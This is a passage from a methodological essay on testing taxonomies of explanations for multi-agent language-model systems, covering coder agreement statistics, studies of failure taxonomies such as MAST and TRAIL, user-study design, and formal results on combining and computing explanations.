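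*Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) draws on the research literature and on GitHub, where developers record problems with their systems, and converts both into a common unit, the "failure episode", before classifying anything. Explanations need a common unit too. In a report on the fare, an engineer might write that the search agent misreported one fare and that the orchestrator generally approves whatever it receives. The first claim covers one step and the second covers many runs, so two coders who receive the whole report could disagree because they looked at different sentences. It would be better to give them one claim at a time, with the event it explains and a record of how someone produced the claim.

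Rare categories need extra examples. If 5% of explanations are intrinsic, a random sample of 100 will contain about five, too few to show whether coders can recognise the category. The builder can seek out more and report the category's natural frequency separately. Before anyone sorts the explanations, the builder should also set aside all those from a few systems for a later test.

### Sorting blind

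At least two coders then sort every explanation using written definitions, without seeing each other's choices or the builder's. Ideally, they took no part in writing the definitions. They need to know the explanation target, because the right category can depend on it.

Suppose two coders sort 100 explanations as follows.

| | Coder B: post hoc | Coder B: intrinsic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Coder A: post hoc** | 70 | 10 | 80 |
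| **Coder A: intrinsic** | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| **Total** | 80 | 20 | 100 |

They agree on 80 of the 100, which sounds good. But each coder chose "post hoc" 80% of the time, so they would often agree even if their choices had nothing to do with each other. By chance alone, both would say "post hoc" for 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the explanations and "intrinsic" for 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, a total of 68%. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining distance the coders covered:

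κ = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375.

With 100 explanations, the 95% interval runs from about 0.15 to 0.60. Sorting 400 would halve its width.

Kappa also depends on the mix of categories. If the coders had agreed on 40 post hoc and 40 intrinsic explanations and disagreed on the other 20, with each coder calling ten of those intrinsic, raw agreement would still be 80%, but chance agreement would fall to 50% and kappa would rise to 0.60. A paper should therefore print the whole table. With the original counts, the table shows that agreement is weak on the intrinsic category, since at least one coder called 30 explanations intrinsic but both did so for only ten.

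The builder should next read the 20 disputed explanations. If most are reasoning traces, a rule that coders must first name the behaviour being explained might fix the problem. If the disputes follow no pattern, people may be unable to apply the distinction at all, and the builder should merge the categories. Either way, the coders should then label a fresh batch, because agreement on the explanations that prompted the new wording would overstate how well it works.

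### How well people agree about failures

The best-known taxonomy for language-model teams is MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, which Cemri and colleagues introduced in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025). They used 200 traces from seven open-source frameworks, averaging more than 15,000 lines each. Six expert annotators applied grounded theory, which means they derived the categories from the material instead of starting with a list. They identified 14 failure modes in three groups: faults in the system's design, misalignment between agents, and faults in checking the work. The orchestrator's approval at step 4 is easy to classify because one mode covers missing or incomplete verification.

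Three annotators independently labelled 15 traces and reached a kappa of 0.88, which is high agreement. But 15 traces is a small sample for testing 14 modes, some of which are unlikely to have occurred more than once or twice.

Later users of MAST haven't always matched its level of agreement between coders. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) reduced MAST's 14 modes to four categories that can overlap. Three annotators with software backgrounds practised on examples, then marked every category that applied to a run and chose a primary one. Their agreement on the primary category was 0.62 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two coders. Having fewer categories doesn't necessarily make the task easier, because picking the main fault in a run that has several is harder than noticing that each is present. An agreement figure applies to particular coders doing a particular task, so anyone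 who reuses a taxonomy for another task should measure agreement again.

*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) offers less convincing evidence of agreement. Four annotators with experience in software engineering and log debugging marked 841 errors in 148 traces of agents answering GAIA questions and repairing software. The taxonomy covers reasoning, planning and coordination, and system execution, including faults such as a missing access key. Reviewers then checked the labels in 63 traces and changed 5.63% of the spans (recorded model or tool calls) in the software traces and 5.31% in the GAIA traces. Deshpande and colleagues interpret this as high agreement between annotators.

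However, reviewers who correct existing labels may leave a doubtful one alone. Most spans also contain no error, which makes agreement easy. The percentages correspond to about 62 changes among 1,141 spans. Across the whole dataset, only 575 of 1,987 spans contain an error. If the reviewed traces were typical and every change concerned a span with an error, the reviewers changed nearly a fifth of the spans with errors. A kappa from independent labels would have removed the doubt about agreement. The list of changes is still useful, because a third of those in the software traces involved "resource abuse", such as calling a tool over and over, which suggests that this definition needs work.

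Agreement can also differ sharply between parts of the same scheme. *ATBench* (2026) classifies unsafe runs by the source of the risk, the way the agent failed and the harm that could follow. Three graduate students who sorted 50 runs matched the benchmark's final labels 84.7% of the time on both source and harm, but only 67.3% of the time on the type of failure. Agreement can also be higher on broad categories than on narrow ones. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), annotators who could see the taxonomy had an average overlap (shared labels divided by all labels used) of 0.82 on broad categories and 0.73 on narrow ones. Neither study's figures are corrected for chance, so they can't be compared with a kappa.

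Researchers testing an explanation taxonomy should report coder agreement for each distinction, because a single average would hide differences between them. Coders might easily agree on whether an explanation covers one run or many but still disagree about whether it is intrinsic.

Coders can disagree even when the definitions are good. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), three annotators marked the steps they thought had caused a failure. Of the steps marked at least once, 16.2% were marked by all three annotators and 56.1% by only one. The paper argues that several perspectives can be reasonable, and *DoVer*, a debugging method presented at ICLR in 2026, supports this by finding that different interventions can independently repair the same failed task. A builder can check whether the definitions are at fault by showing coders each other's reasons. If a coder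 realizes they misread a definition, its wording needs fixing, but if the coders accept each other's answers, the scheme needs to allow more than one label.

### Trying the categories on unfamiliar systems

The builder then uses the explanations set aside earlier to test the taxonomy's coverage. Coders sort them with the same definitions, plus an "other" category for anything that doesn't fit. The builder should decide beforehand what share of "other" is acceptable. A small sample gives only limited evidence of good coverage. Even if none of 30 new explanations falls into "other", the true rate could be almost 10%.

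*Why Agentic Workflows Fail* tested MAST this way by mapping its own 65 types of failure to MAST's 14 modes. It found that 63% of its GitHub episodes fell under types with no counterpart in MAST. It also examined 50 episodes one by one and judged that MAST couldn't express 39 of them. The comparison is somewhat unfair to MAST, because the 65 types came partly from the same GitHub material and MAST's modes did not. MAST also makes finer distinctions about coordination between agents, which was its subject.

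The two ways of judging coverage didn't agree well either. The mapping of types implied that MAST couldn't express 33 of the 50 episodes, and it agreed with the individual judgements on only 36 episodes. Reconstructing the agreement table from these numbers gives a kappa of about 0.32. Judging whether an episode fits the taxonomy evidently needs its own two blind coders.

Other researchers have changed MAST to suit their systems. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) adapts it to single agents that operate a computer. It drops the failure modes that only occur in teams, and treats a breakdown in communication as a failure to carry information from one step to the next. It also adds a category for clicks on the wrong part of the screen. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studies agents that work for different people or organisations and keep their states private.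 Three modes, including a reset of the shared conversation, don't arise there because the agents share no process. Other modes change meaning. For example, when an airline's agent conceals the cheapest fare, it fails the traveller but serves the airline.

*MAADBench* (2026) adds two groups, one for agents that lack the ability to do a task and one for errors that spread from earlier ones. Its code assigns each failed action a category based on the error the action returns. Two runs of the code will always agree, even if the categories give no insight into the failures. One rule labels a failure "error propagation" whenever an earlier action on the same puzzle failed, even though the later action might have failed anyway.

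These revisions suggest that when an explanation taxonomy fails on new systems, its builder can either add categories or keep the list short and state which systems it covers. The second is better when the missing cases depend on a feature that the original systems lacked. A category can also be empty because the systems tested could not produce examples of it. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026), which applies MAST to agents that consult stronger models, points out that some failure modes can occur only if agents communicate. Similarly, explanations collected from a single agent will contain no messages between agents, but this is not evidence against having a category for them.

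### Why explanations are harder to classify than failures

A coder can usually find a failure mode in the trace, but an explanation's category depends on facts outside its text. The sentence "The search agent mixed up two fares" could be the search agent's reply to a complaint, an auditing program's finding, or a stored note that led the orchestrator to check a later fare. Coders who received only the sentence would have to guess its category, and they could reach a high kappa just by making the same guesses.

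An explanation can be classified correctly and still be false, so it needs a further test after classification. If nobody in a trace compared the report with the tool's output, a coder is right to record a missing check. *Bridging Human Interpretation and Machine Representation* (2026), a survey of qualitative research with language models, places MAST among works that sort observations into themes without adding interpretive explanations. Saying that the missing check explains the purchase requires a claim about what would have happened with a check, and agreement between coders cannot establish that.

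Coders also make different judgements with the two kinds of taxonomy. A run can show several failure modes at once, so a coder may tick all that apply. The standard explanation categories are supposed to be mutually exclusive, so the coder has to choose one even in borderline cases such as reasoning traces. MAST's procedure is worth copying, but its kappa of 0.88 is no reason to expect a similar figure for "intrinsic" and "post hoc".

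### Whether a label predicts anything

A taxonomy is useful only if people can learn something new about an explanation from its category, such as how faithful it is, what resources it takes to produce or whether repairs based on it work. Agreement between coders isn't enough to show this, because they could also agree perfectly on whether an explanation has an even number of words.

The builder can measure these things for a few hundred explanations and check whether the categories predict them in the systems set aside earlier. For faithfulness, a test of dependence would be circular if an explanation counts as intrinsic only when later behaviour depends on it. More informative tests would check whether the explanation leaves out a known influence, such as a planted hint, or whether an engineer who follows it repairs the run.

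TRAIL provides a small example of error categories that may predict impact. Annotators rated about 44% of errors in generating output as low impact, whereas hallucinations often affected the agent's behaviour a lot. But the same people assigned the category and the impact, so one judgement may have influenced the other. In a test of explanation categories, one group should sort the explanations and another should measure what the categories are meant to predict.

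Suppose repairs based on intrinsic explanations work 60% of the time and repairs based on post hoc ones work 45% of the time. Before attributing the difference to the categories, the builder should compare explanations of the same runs, since most intrinsic explanations come from workflows, which may be easier to repair. The builder should also check how much results vary within each category. If one post hoc method succeeds 75% of the time and another 15%, the label "post hoc" is a poor guide, and people would do better to choose by method. The builder should then split the category by whatever distinguishes the good methods from the bad, such as whether someone tested the explanation with a rerun.

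### What user studies have compared

A category that predicts faithfulness may still not help anyone. Several groups have tested explanation tools for agents on people, and *DiLLS* (Sheng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) is one of the more careful of these studies. Its tool organises a run into three layers: the overall plan, the actions that serve it, and the detailed operations. It also questions the agents in ordinary language to get information missing from the log, such as how an agent judged its own progress.

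Twelve developers each diagnosed two failed runs of Magentic-One, a Microsoft system with an orchestrator and four specialised agents. They had 20 minutes per run and used the tool for one and a chronological log for the other. The researchers balanced the pairings of runs and displays across developers. On average, developers reported 3.67 failures with the tool and 2.25 with the log. Their average confidence was 4.50 out of 5 with the tool and 3.42 with the log. Most of the difference in reported failures came from poor plans and skipped actions, which a reader can notice only by comparing distant parts of a run.

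The developers also agreed more with each other when they used the tool. Of the failures found with the tool, 58% were reported by all three people who examined the run, compared with 20% of those found with the log. The smallest counts that fit these percentages are 7 of 12 and 2 of 10, and a difference of that size could fairly easily arise by chance (two-sided p-value of about 0.10). The tool also marks actions as failed, so people may have agreed because they followed the same marks. Sheng and colleagues did not have participants test their diagnoses by changing the system, so the results show only how many failures people reported and how sure they felt, and some of the extra failures may be false alarms.

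The study can't show which kind of explanation helped, because the tool combines summaries, self-reports and the original log. One participant compared the tool's filters to "global explainability for AI models", although the display covered only a single run. Sorting the components by kind of explanation would have been the first step towards finding out which ones helped.

Two other tools have similar evidence, but their user studies did not compare categories of explanation. *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025) presents AGDebugger, which lets developers edit an earlier message and restart the agents from there. Its user study had 14 participants. *XAgen* (2025) combines a visual log, human feedback and a model that looks for errors. Eight participants tried it and found failures easier to locate and to attribute to an agent or a step. The human evaluation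 of trace reports by Vineis and colleagues compared ways of writing one kind of explanation, so it did not compare categories either.

*Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to such a test, because it kept the task and the agent the same and varied the content of the explanation. In a preregistered study, 48 people first stated their beliefs about a question that a data-analysis agent would answer. They then saw either a single analysis with an extreme result or several analyses that made different but defensible choices, and stated their beliefs again. People who saw alternatives moved less towards the extreme result and ended closer to the middle of the possible answers. They also reported more mental effort, some of it useful. Showing nine alternatives was little better than showing three.

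This is good evidence that a person who sees only the path an agent took can rely on it too much, even when the agent made no mistake. However, the study compared showing one path with showing several, and both displays were post hoc. The participants were also interpreting a result rather than finding out why a team of agents failed.

### An experiment that compares categories

The missing experiment would randomly assign people to a type of explanation and measure how often they diagnose a failure correctly. To compare intrinsic with post hoc explanations, one group could see the messages, rules and plans that produced the behaviour, highlighted in the log. The other group could see accounts generated afterwards by separate procedures. Both groups would have the full log, equal time and explanations of about the same length.

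Each category should include several methods, perhaps four, so that the researchers can check whether methods differ more between categories than within them. With only one method per category, the experiment would again compare just two tools.

Researchers should prepare the right answers as carefully as the explanations. They could plant one fault in each run, such as the swapped fare conditions at step 3, and confirm with reruns that correcting it usually leads to success. Different repairs can make the same run succeed, so researchers should also accept any other diagnosis whose repair works in reruns. Scoring people against one annotator's opinion would add noise because annotators seldom choose the same step.

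Suppose 50% of people succeed with one type of explanation, and the researchers want to detect an improvement to 65%. For the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, each group needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.65 × 0.35) / 0.15² ≈ 167

people, or 334 in all. With 24 people per group, the experiment could reliably detect only a jump from 50% to about 85%. Adding a third group that sees only the log would show whether either type helps at all. If the researchers then correct for making three comparisons, each group needs about 223 people.

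Finding hundreds of developers is difficult, but each can diagnose more than one run. Answers from the same person resemble each other, so four diagnoses from one person carry less information than four from different people. If the correlation between one person's answers is 0.2, the researchers need 1 + 3 × 0.2 = 1.6 times as many answers as they would if each came from a different person, which comes to 67 people per group with four runs each. They should spread the diagnoses over many runs and several systems, because otherwise the result might depend on one unusually clear failure.

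A related design would test the distinction between explanations of one run and explanations of many. Half the participants would diagnose a single failed booking, and half would predict what the system will do on its next few bookings. If explanations of one run raise success on the first task by 15 points, and explanations of many runs raise it on the second by the same amount, 84 people in each of the four groups would be enough to detect that pattern. This result would support the taxonomy more strongly than one type of explanation doing better overall, because the categories are meant to help people choose the right explanation for a task.

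An experiment with people should include some explanations that are false but plausible. A format that helps people when an explanation is right may also make them accept one that is wrong, and testing only true explanations would not reveal this.

With 167 people per group, the estimated difference would have a margin of error of about ten points. If the estimate were close to zero, a company choosing explanations for debugging could safely ignore claims that one category has a large advantage over the other, though the categories could still matter for some other task. The builder should then drop the claim of benefit for debugging or look for a distinction that does affect diagnosis.

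### Language models as coders

Language models can sort thousands of explanations more cheaply than people can, but the evidence on how well they sort failures is mixed. According to *Ask Your Advisor*, MAST's original validation found that a model annotator had 94% accuracy and a kappa of 0.77 against experts. If both figures describe the same labels, about 74% agreement would be expected by chance, presumably because most failure modes are absent from most traces. Against human labels, the pipeline in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* had an F1 score, which penalises both missed and wrong labels, of 0.91 on broad categories and 0.84 on narrow ones.

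Results on TRAIL were much worse. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, identified both the category and the location of errors with 11% accuracy overall, and three of the eight models couldn't fit the software traces into their context. The models were from early 2025, and newer ones would probably do better. The task was also harder than sorting explanations, because the models had to find the errors before categorizing them, while a judge of explanations would be given each explanation to sort.

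People are still needed even when several models act as judges. *MAESTRO* (2026) gave three models the same inputs and the same definitions of failure, and they still disagreed about the detailed causes. The models saw only the system's final response and the correct answer, so some of the disagreement may come from missing evidence. Agreement could be just as misleading, since models with similar training may share a mistake.

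In the kappa example, a judge that called all 100 explanations post hoc would match each human coder 80% of the time, as often as the two humans matched each other, but its kappa with either of them would be zero. A builder should therefore first have people sort a few hundred explanations, then compare, for each category, the judge's agreement with each coder to the coders' agreement with each other. Repeating the test with the categories in a different order would show whether the judge favours the first one listed. If the judge passes, it can sort the rest while people check a random sample.

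A model shouldn't sort explanations it wrote itself. Neither a model judge nor a human reader can tell from the text alone whether an explanation is faithful.

### What published schemes report

The table covers the main schemes for explaining agents, with MAST and TRAIL for comparison. "None found" means that a check of the work found no such result, though an appendix or later study could contain one. Raza and colleagues leave user studies to future work, and Woodgate and colleagues derive their dimensions from a literature review. *Position*, the paper on contracts, supports its proposal with case studies, which can show that someone can fill in a contract but not that two people would fill it in the same way. The only user test covers one of the eight dimensions that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues use to describe displays of alternative paths.

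| Scheme | Coder agreement | Coverage of new systems | Predictive value | Benefit to users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raza and colleagues | None found | None found | None found | Not tested |
| Chaduvula and colleagues | None found | None found | Partial: compares SHAP with a rubric on single agents | None found |
| Woodgate and colleagues | None found | None found | None found | None found |
| Yan and colleagues | None found | None found | None found | None found |
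| *Position* | None found | Case studies in three fields | None found | None found |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues | None found | None found | None found | Yes, for one dimension, with 48 people |
| MAST (failures) | Kappa 0.88 on 15 traces | Tested by others: 11 of 50 GitHub episodes fit | Partial: a later study links merged categories to repairs | None found |
| TRAIL (failures) | Share of labels changed at review, no kappa | None found | Partial: impact differs by category, with the same annotators judging both | None found |

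## What can be proved about a taxonomy of explanations

A proof can show that every explanation, including those nobody has written yet, fits a named category. Without one, coders could sort a thousand explanations without using the "other" category, and the next might still fit nowhere. A proof can't establish whether the categories are useful; that still requires studies of coders and users.

### Completeness, exclusivity and independence

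An axis of a taxonomy, such as intrinsic versus post hoc, is a rule for labelling explanations. It is complete if every explanation gets at least one label, and exclusive if no explanation gets more than one. Two axes are independent if every combination of their labels can occur.

Two counterexamples prove that the usual definitions of "intrinsic" (readable from the part that produces the behaviour) and "post hoc" (built by a separate procedure) are neither complete nor exclusive. Suppose the search agent writes a line of reasoning that has no effect on anything it does later. The line didn't help produce the behaviour, and no separate procedure built it, so neither label applies. Now suppose an auditing agent summarises the failed booking, and the company saves the summary in a memory that the orchestrator reads before the next booking. A separate procedure built the summary, but it is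 also readable text that shapes the orchestrator's next decision, so both labels apply.

The simplest repair is to define "post hoc" as "not intrinsic". Every explanation then has exactly one label on the axis, although "post hoc" now includes idle reasoning as well as SHAP charts.

More formal definitions can still have these problems. *Categorical Foundation of Explainable AI* (Barbiero, Fioravanti and colleagues, 2023) defines the standard categories using category theory, the mathematics of processes and how they combine, and sorts methods by what they receive. A model-agnostic method receives a model's inputs and outputs, while a model-specific method also receives its parameters. A post hoc method receives the inputs, outputs and parameters of a trained model. The paper lists LIME as both post hoc and model-agnostic, but LIME meets the paper's definition of "post hoc" only if it receives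 the parameters and ignores them. It would then receive the same information as a model-specific method. Requiring a model-specific method to use the parameters would remove the overlap.

Barbiero and colleagues also count every intrinsic method as model-specific. These two axes are therefore not independent, and a coder who has recorded a method as "intrinsic" adds no information by also recording whether it is model-specific.

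Whether an explanation is intrinsic or post hoc is independent of its place in the grid of occasions and parts, as the fare example proves. An engineer can assemble a post hoc explanation for each of the nine cells from logs. If the company's software follows a workflow graph, the graph also supplies an intrinsic explanation for each cell, including why the search agent ran at step 2, why the orchestrator received the search agent's report, and why payment always comes last. All 18 combinations can therefore occur, though not necessarily equally often. In practice, most intrinsic explanations may cover many runs.

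### Schemes built from yes-or-no markers

A scheme based on yes-or-no questions is complete and exclusive by construction, because n questions have 2ⁿ possible sets of answers and every item has exactly one of them. The eight evidence configurations for traces come from three such questions. Vineis and colleagues ensure that each question has an answer by setting a marker to "open" whenever no valid pointer supports "satisfied".

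This guarantee doesn't make the labels reliable. A coder who answered at random would also put every requirement in exactly one of the eight rows. In the actual procedure, a language model proposes an answer for each of the three markers and code looks up the matching row, so one wrong answer puts the requirement in the wrong row. If the model gets each marker right 95% of the time and its errors are independent, all three are right only 0.95³ ≈ 86% of the time. At 90% per marker, the figure falls to 73%.

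Adding markers makes this worse. Ten markers produce 1,024 rows, most of which would probably never contain an example. At 95% accuracy per marker, only 60% of the labels would be right.

### A proposition about boundaries and time

Defining "post hoc" as "not intrinsic" still lets the label of the auditor's summary change while its text stays the same. Suppose the booking fails on Monday, and the auditor writes that the search agent mixed up two fares and that someone should compare that agent's reports with the tool's output. On Tuesday, the orchestrator retrieves the summary and checks a report before approving it.

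Let B be the system boundary and t the time of the behaviour to be explained. A readable text is intrinsic relative to B and t if a component inside B produced it and the behaviour depended on it. Otherwise, it is post hoc.

**Proposition.** The text of an explanation, the boundary and the time together determine whether the explanation is intrinsic or post hoc. The text alone isn't enough, and neither is the text with only the boundary or only the time.

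The proof needs only the auditor's summary:

| What is inside the boundary | Monday's purchase | Tuesday's check |
|---|---|---|
| The three agents | Post hoc | Post hoc, because the summary arrives from outside, like the traveller's request |
| The three agents and their memory | Post hoc, because the summary didn't exist yet | Intrinsic, if the orchestrator wouldn't have checked without it |

The label changes with time in the bottom row, where the boundary is fixed, and with the boundary in the right-hand column, where the time is fixed. Once both the boundary and the time are fixed, each condition in the definition is either met or not, so exactly one label applies.

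The last step assumes that people have agreed on how much dependence is enough to call something part of the mechanism. In the poker experiments in *TriEx*, for example, changing an opponent's profile altered only about a quarter of actions, so whether the profile qualifies depends on the threshold chosen.

Each label should be recorded with the system boundary and the time it applies to, for example "post hoc for Monday's purchase, with the agents and their memory inside the system". The log should also note each time an agent reads a stored summary, because otherwise nobody can tell when that summary, written as a comment on the system, became part of it. This will come up often, since Zhu and colleagues list persistent memory as a standard part of an agentic system. Boundary and time rarely matter for a single fixed model, because explaining one prediction doesn't change the next.

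A false summary of one event can still be a correct intrinsic explanation of another. If the auditor wrongly blames the fare tool for what happened on Monday, and the orchestrator therefore switches to another tool on Tuesday, the summary correctly explains the switch.

### Describing the same system differently

An explanation should also stay in the same category when only the description of the system changes. For example, renaming the agents or converting the log to another format shouldn't turn an intrinsic explanation into a post hoc one. Barbiero and colleagues cite older results in logic showing that a sentence keeps its truth value when someone translates it consistently into another notation. These results don't guarantee that an explanation keeps its category, because a category can depend on more than truth.

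*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) proves that a one-to-one translation of a causal model preserves its behaviour under matching interventions. One of its examples has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two internal variables that each mix both inputs through a 20° rotation. A translation that reverses the rotation gives internal variables that each carry just one input. This translation loses no information, but it makes the claim "a single part carries x₁" true when it was false before.

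Agentic systems have the same problem. If the three travel agents run on one language model with different prompts, an engineer could describe them as a single program that calls the model several times. The logged events would stay the same, but an explanation covering "a pair of agents" would then cover one program. The columns of the grid therefore stay the same only if the new description keeps the same list of parts, so the investigator should record that list along with the boundary.

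Most useful explanations simplify the system, which a one-to-one translation can't do. Causal abstraction is a test of whether a simpler account still matches the system when someone intervenes on it. Let L be the detailed model, H the simpler one, and i an intervention on L. The function τ translates detailed states into simple ones, and ω does the same for interventions. H passes if, for every intervention that ω covers,

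τ(Solve(Lᵢ)) = Solve(H_ω(i)),

where Solve gives the state that results. Intervening on the real system and then simplifying the result must give the same answer as making the corresponding change in the simple account.

A simple account of the fare might have three yes-or-no variables: whether the report called the fare refundable, whether the orchestrator approved it, and whether the system bought it. According to this account, each "yes" leads to the next. An engineer can change the real message to "$380, non-refundable" and see whether the orchestrator still approves the fare. If it does, the account fails, even if it described the original run well.

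Geiger and colleagues prove that dropping variables, merging variables, and merging values of a variable are enough to build any simplification of this kind. The engineer might drop timestamps, combine the orchestrator's prompt and notes into "what the orchestrator knew", and treat every way of saying "refundable" as the same value. If the engineer merged too much, so that the only variable for the message was "the search agent sent a report", the account couldn't distinguish "refundable" from "non-refundable" and so couldn't predict approvals.

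An approximate version replaces the equation with a score for how closely the two sides match. The score depends on which interventions the engineer tests. Suppose the simple account predicts approvals correctly in 95% of runs with an ordinary message and in 40% of runs with an altered one. Its score is 89.5% if one message in ten is altered and 67.5% if half are. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes approximate abstraction as the practical aim of research on the internal mechanisms of large networks.

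The framework allows loops, which suits agents, but Geiger and colleagues leave probability out because they are mainly concerned with deterministic neural networks. A local model with a fixed seed can behave deterministically, but agents whose output varies between runs need a probabilistic version of the theory. Because no one can try every possible message, successful interventions on a team of language-model agents can only support an exact account, though a single failure can refute it. Even so, causal abstraction seems to me the most useful of these theories for agents, because it requires only the ability to change parts of the system and observe the result.

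### Two agents and two date formats

Explanations can also be correct for each agent and still leave out the cause of the system's behaviour. Suppose the search agent writes travel dates as numbers and the booking agent reads them. Each agent independently chooses a day-first or month-first format with equal probability, so "04/05" could mean 4 May or 5 April. The booking succeeds only if the formats match.

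| | Booking agent: day-first | Booking agent: month-first |
|---|---|---|
| **Search agent: day-first** | Succeeds | Fails |
| **Search agent: month-first** | Fails | Succeeds |

Each row contains one success and one failure, so the success rate is 50% whichever format the search agent chooses. Each column does too, so the same is true for the booking agent. The two choices together determine every outcome, but an engineer who studied either agent separately would correctly report that its choice of format makes no difference to the success rate.

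No method of combining the two single-agent reports could recover the missing cause, because a second system with a different cause would produce the same reports. In that system, the formats are irrelevant and the airline's website crashes half the time. Making both agents use one format would raise the success rate to 100% in the first system but leave it at 50% in the second.

The problem can extend to larger groups. If a booking succeeds whenever an even number of agents choose day-first, a record of every choice but one still leaves the chance of success at 50%.

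This argument applies to explanations that average over what the other agents do, but an engineer can find the cause by rerunning one failed booking. If the engineer changes either format and keeps the other fixed, the dates match and the booking succeeds. Shapley values calculated from the pair's actual behaviour also reveal the cause. In a successful run, knowing both formats raises the predicted success rate from 50% to 100%, and each agent gets half of the increase. The example therefore proves that the explanation has to include how the agents' choices fit together, not that the whole can't be explained.

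### When explanations of parts do combine

Explaining each agent separately is enough when the agents' effects simply add together. If the search takes two minutes and the booking takes one, and neither affects the other, the two explanations account for a three-minute run.

When one agent's output becomes another's input, the explanations combine only if they keep whatever the receiving agent uses. Fioravanti, Giannini and colleagues (2025), in *Logic Explanation of AI Classifiers by Categorical Explaining Functors*, prove a version of this for functions that take and return numbers between 0 and 1. Their explanations simplify the numbers, for example by rounding to "yes" or "no". Let δ be the rounding. A function f is coherent if

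δ(f(x)) = δ(f(δ(x))),

meaning that rounding its input first never changes its rounded output. They prove that if two functions are coherent, combining their explanations gives the explanation of the combined function.

One of their counterexamples fits the fare system. Suppose the search agent gives a non-refundable fare a score of 0.2 for being refundable, and the orchestrator approves any score above zero. If scores are rounded to 0 or 1 at a threshold of 0.5, the search agent's explanation is "it reports non-refundable fares as non-refundable", and the orchestrator's is "it approves a 1 and rejects a 0". Together, these explanations predict a rejection, but the orchestrator actually receives 0.2 and approves the fare. Each explanation correctly describes its agent's behavior under rounding, but the combined prediction is wrong because rounding turned the 0.2 into a 0.

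Correcting the parts separately doesn't solve this in general. Fioravanti and colleagues prove that any rule that replaces incoherent functions with coherent ones and leaves coherent functions unchanged will sometimes give a different result when applied to the parts than when applied to the whole.

Typed messages avoid the problem at the interface between two agents. If the search agent can send only "yes" or "no", rounding its output changes nothing, so δ(f(x)) = f(x). Then δ(g(δ(f(x)))) = δ(g(f(x))) for any receiving function g, and the explanations combine. The proof covers only what passes through the typed field, not information that the orchestrator reads as free text or that the two agents share through a memory.

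Fioravanti and colleagues tested their method on synthetic logic problems, not on agents, but their condition suggests a useful experiment for language-model agents. An engineer can replace a message with the simplified version used in the explanation and see whether the receiver acts the same way. If it does, that would be evidence that the explanations combine, but free text allows too many possible messages to check them all.

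### How hard explanations are to compute

Some explanations exist but take too long to find. Researchers study this by asking how computing time grows with the number of input features. "Polynomial" time grows no faster than some fixed power of that number. No known polynomial-time method solves every case of an NP-complete or coNP-complete problem, and most researchers believe none exists. Problems in a class called Σ₂ᴾ can be harder still.

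Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, define a local sufficient reason as a set of features whose values guarantee one particular decision, whatever values the other features take. A global sufficient reason is a set that does this for every possible input. Suppose a program approves a fare if it is refundable and under $400, or if the traveller has confirmed it. For a fare that meets all three conditions, the confirmation alone is a local sufficient reason, and so are the price and refund conditions together. The only global sufficient reason is the set of all three features.

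The table shows how hard it is to find the smallest sufficient reason.

| Model | Local | Global |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | Polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Decision tree | NP-complete | Polynomial |
| Neural network | Σ₂ᴾ-complete | coNP-complete |

For trees and neural networks, global explanations are easier to find than local ones because a single decision can have exponentially many minimal local reasons, while every model has just one minimal global reason, the list of features that can ever change the answer. A program can find this list by starting with every feature and removing each one that makes no difference, in any order. However, the list doesn't show how the features affect the answer, so the result applies only to a limited kind of global explanation. For linear classifiers, even the list is hard to find, because whether a small weight can ever change the decision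 depends on all the ways the other weights can add up.

These theorems assume a fixed classifier with yes-or-no inputs and outputs, although many of them extend to numerical inputs. A language-model agent reads long texts, makes random choices and changes its own later inputs, so the polynomial-time results don't carry over to it. The hardness results still apply to any method meant to explain every agentic system, because an agent could call any such neural network as a tool and repeat its answer, and the method would then have to explain that network. A particular system may still be easy to explain.

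A later paper, *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025), comes closer to teams by examining how much harder it is to explain a decision when several models vote on it. A program can check a proposed sufficient reason in polynomial time for a single decision tree or linear classifier, but the same check is coNP-complete for an ensemble of them. The check generally stays hard even if each member has a small fixed size. Two linear classifiers are enough to make it hard, but a small number of trees remains manageable for several kinds of explanation. Three trees with 50 endpoints each have at most 125,000 combinations of endpoints, which a computer can check one by one.

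This result proves that a system made of readable parts can be hard to explain as a whole, even when the parts don't communicate. It isn't a theory of agent teams, because the voting models all receive the same input and exchange no messages. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (2025) also studies trees and ensembles, and leaves open when weighted voting might allow efficient methods.

Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026), in *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI*, report that counterfactual explanations are also often hard to compute, and that under certain assumptions even good approximations are hard to find. This matters less for reruns, because an engineer who tests one corrected message doesn't have to search for the smallest change that would have saved the booking. For a run with 20 messages and one alternative for each, that search would have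 over a million combinations to consider.

Estimating a proportion is also much easier than proving a guarantee. For a neural network, calculating the exact share of inputs that give the same decision when certain features are fixed is at least as hard as any NP-complete problem. But 1,000 random samples are enough to estimate that share to within about three percentage points, however many features there are. An engineer could keep the message at step 3 fixed, randomly vary the rest of the orchestrator's context, and count how often the orchestrator still approves the fare.
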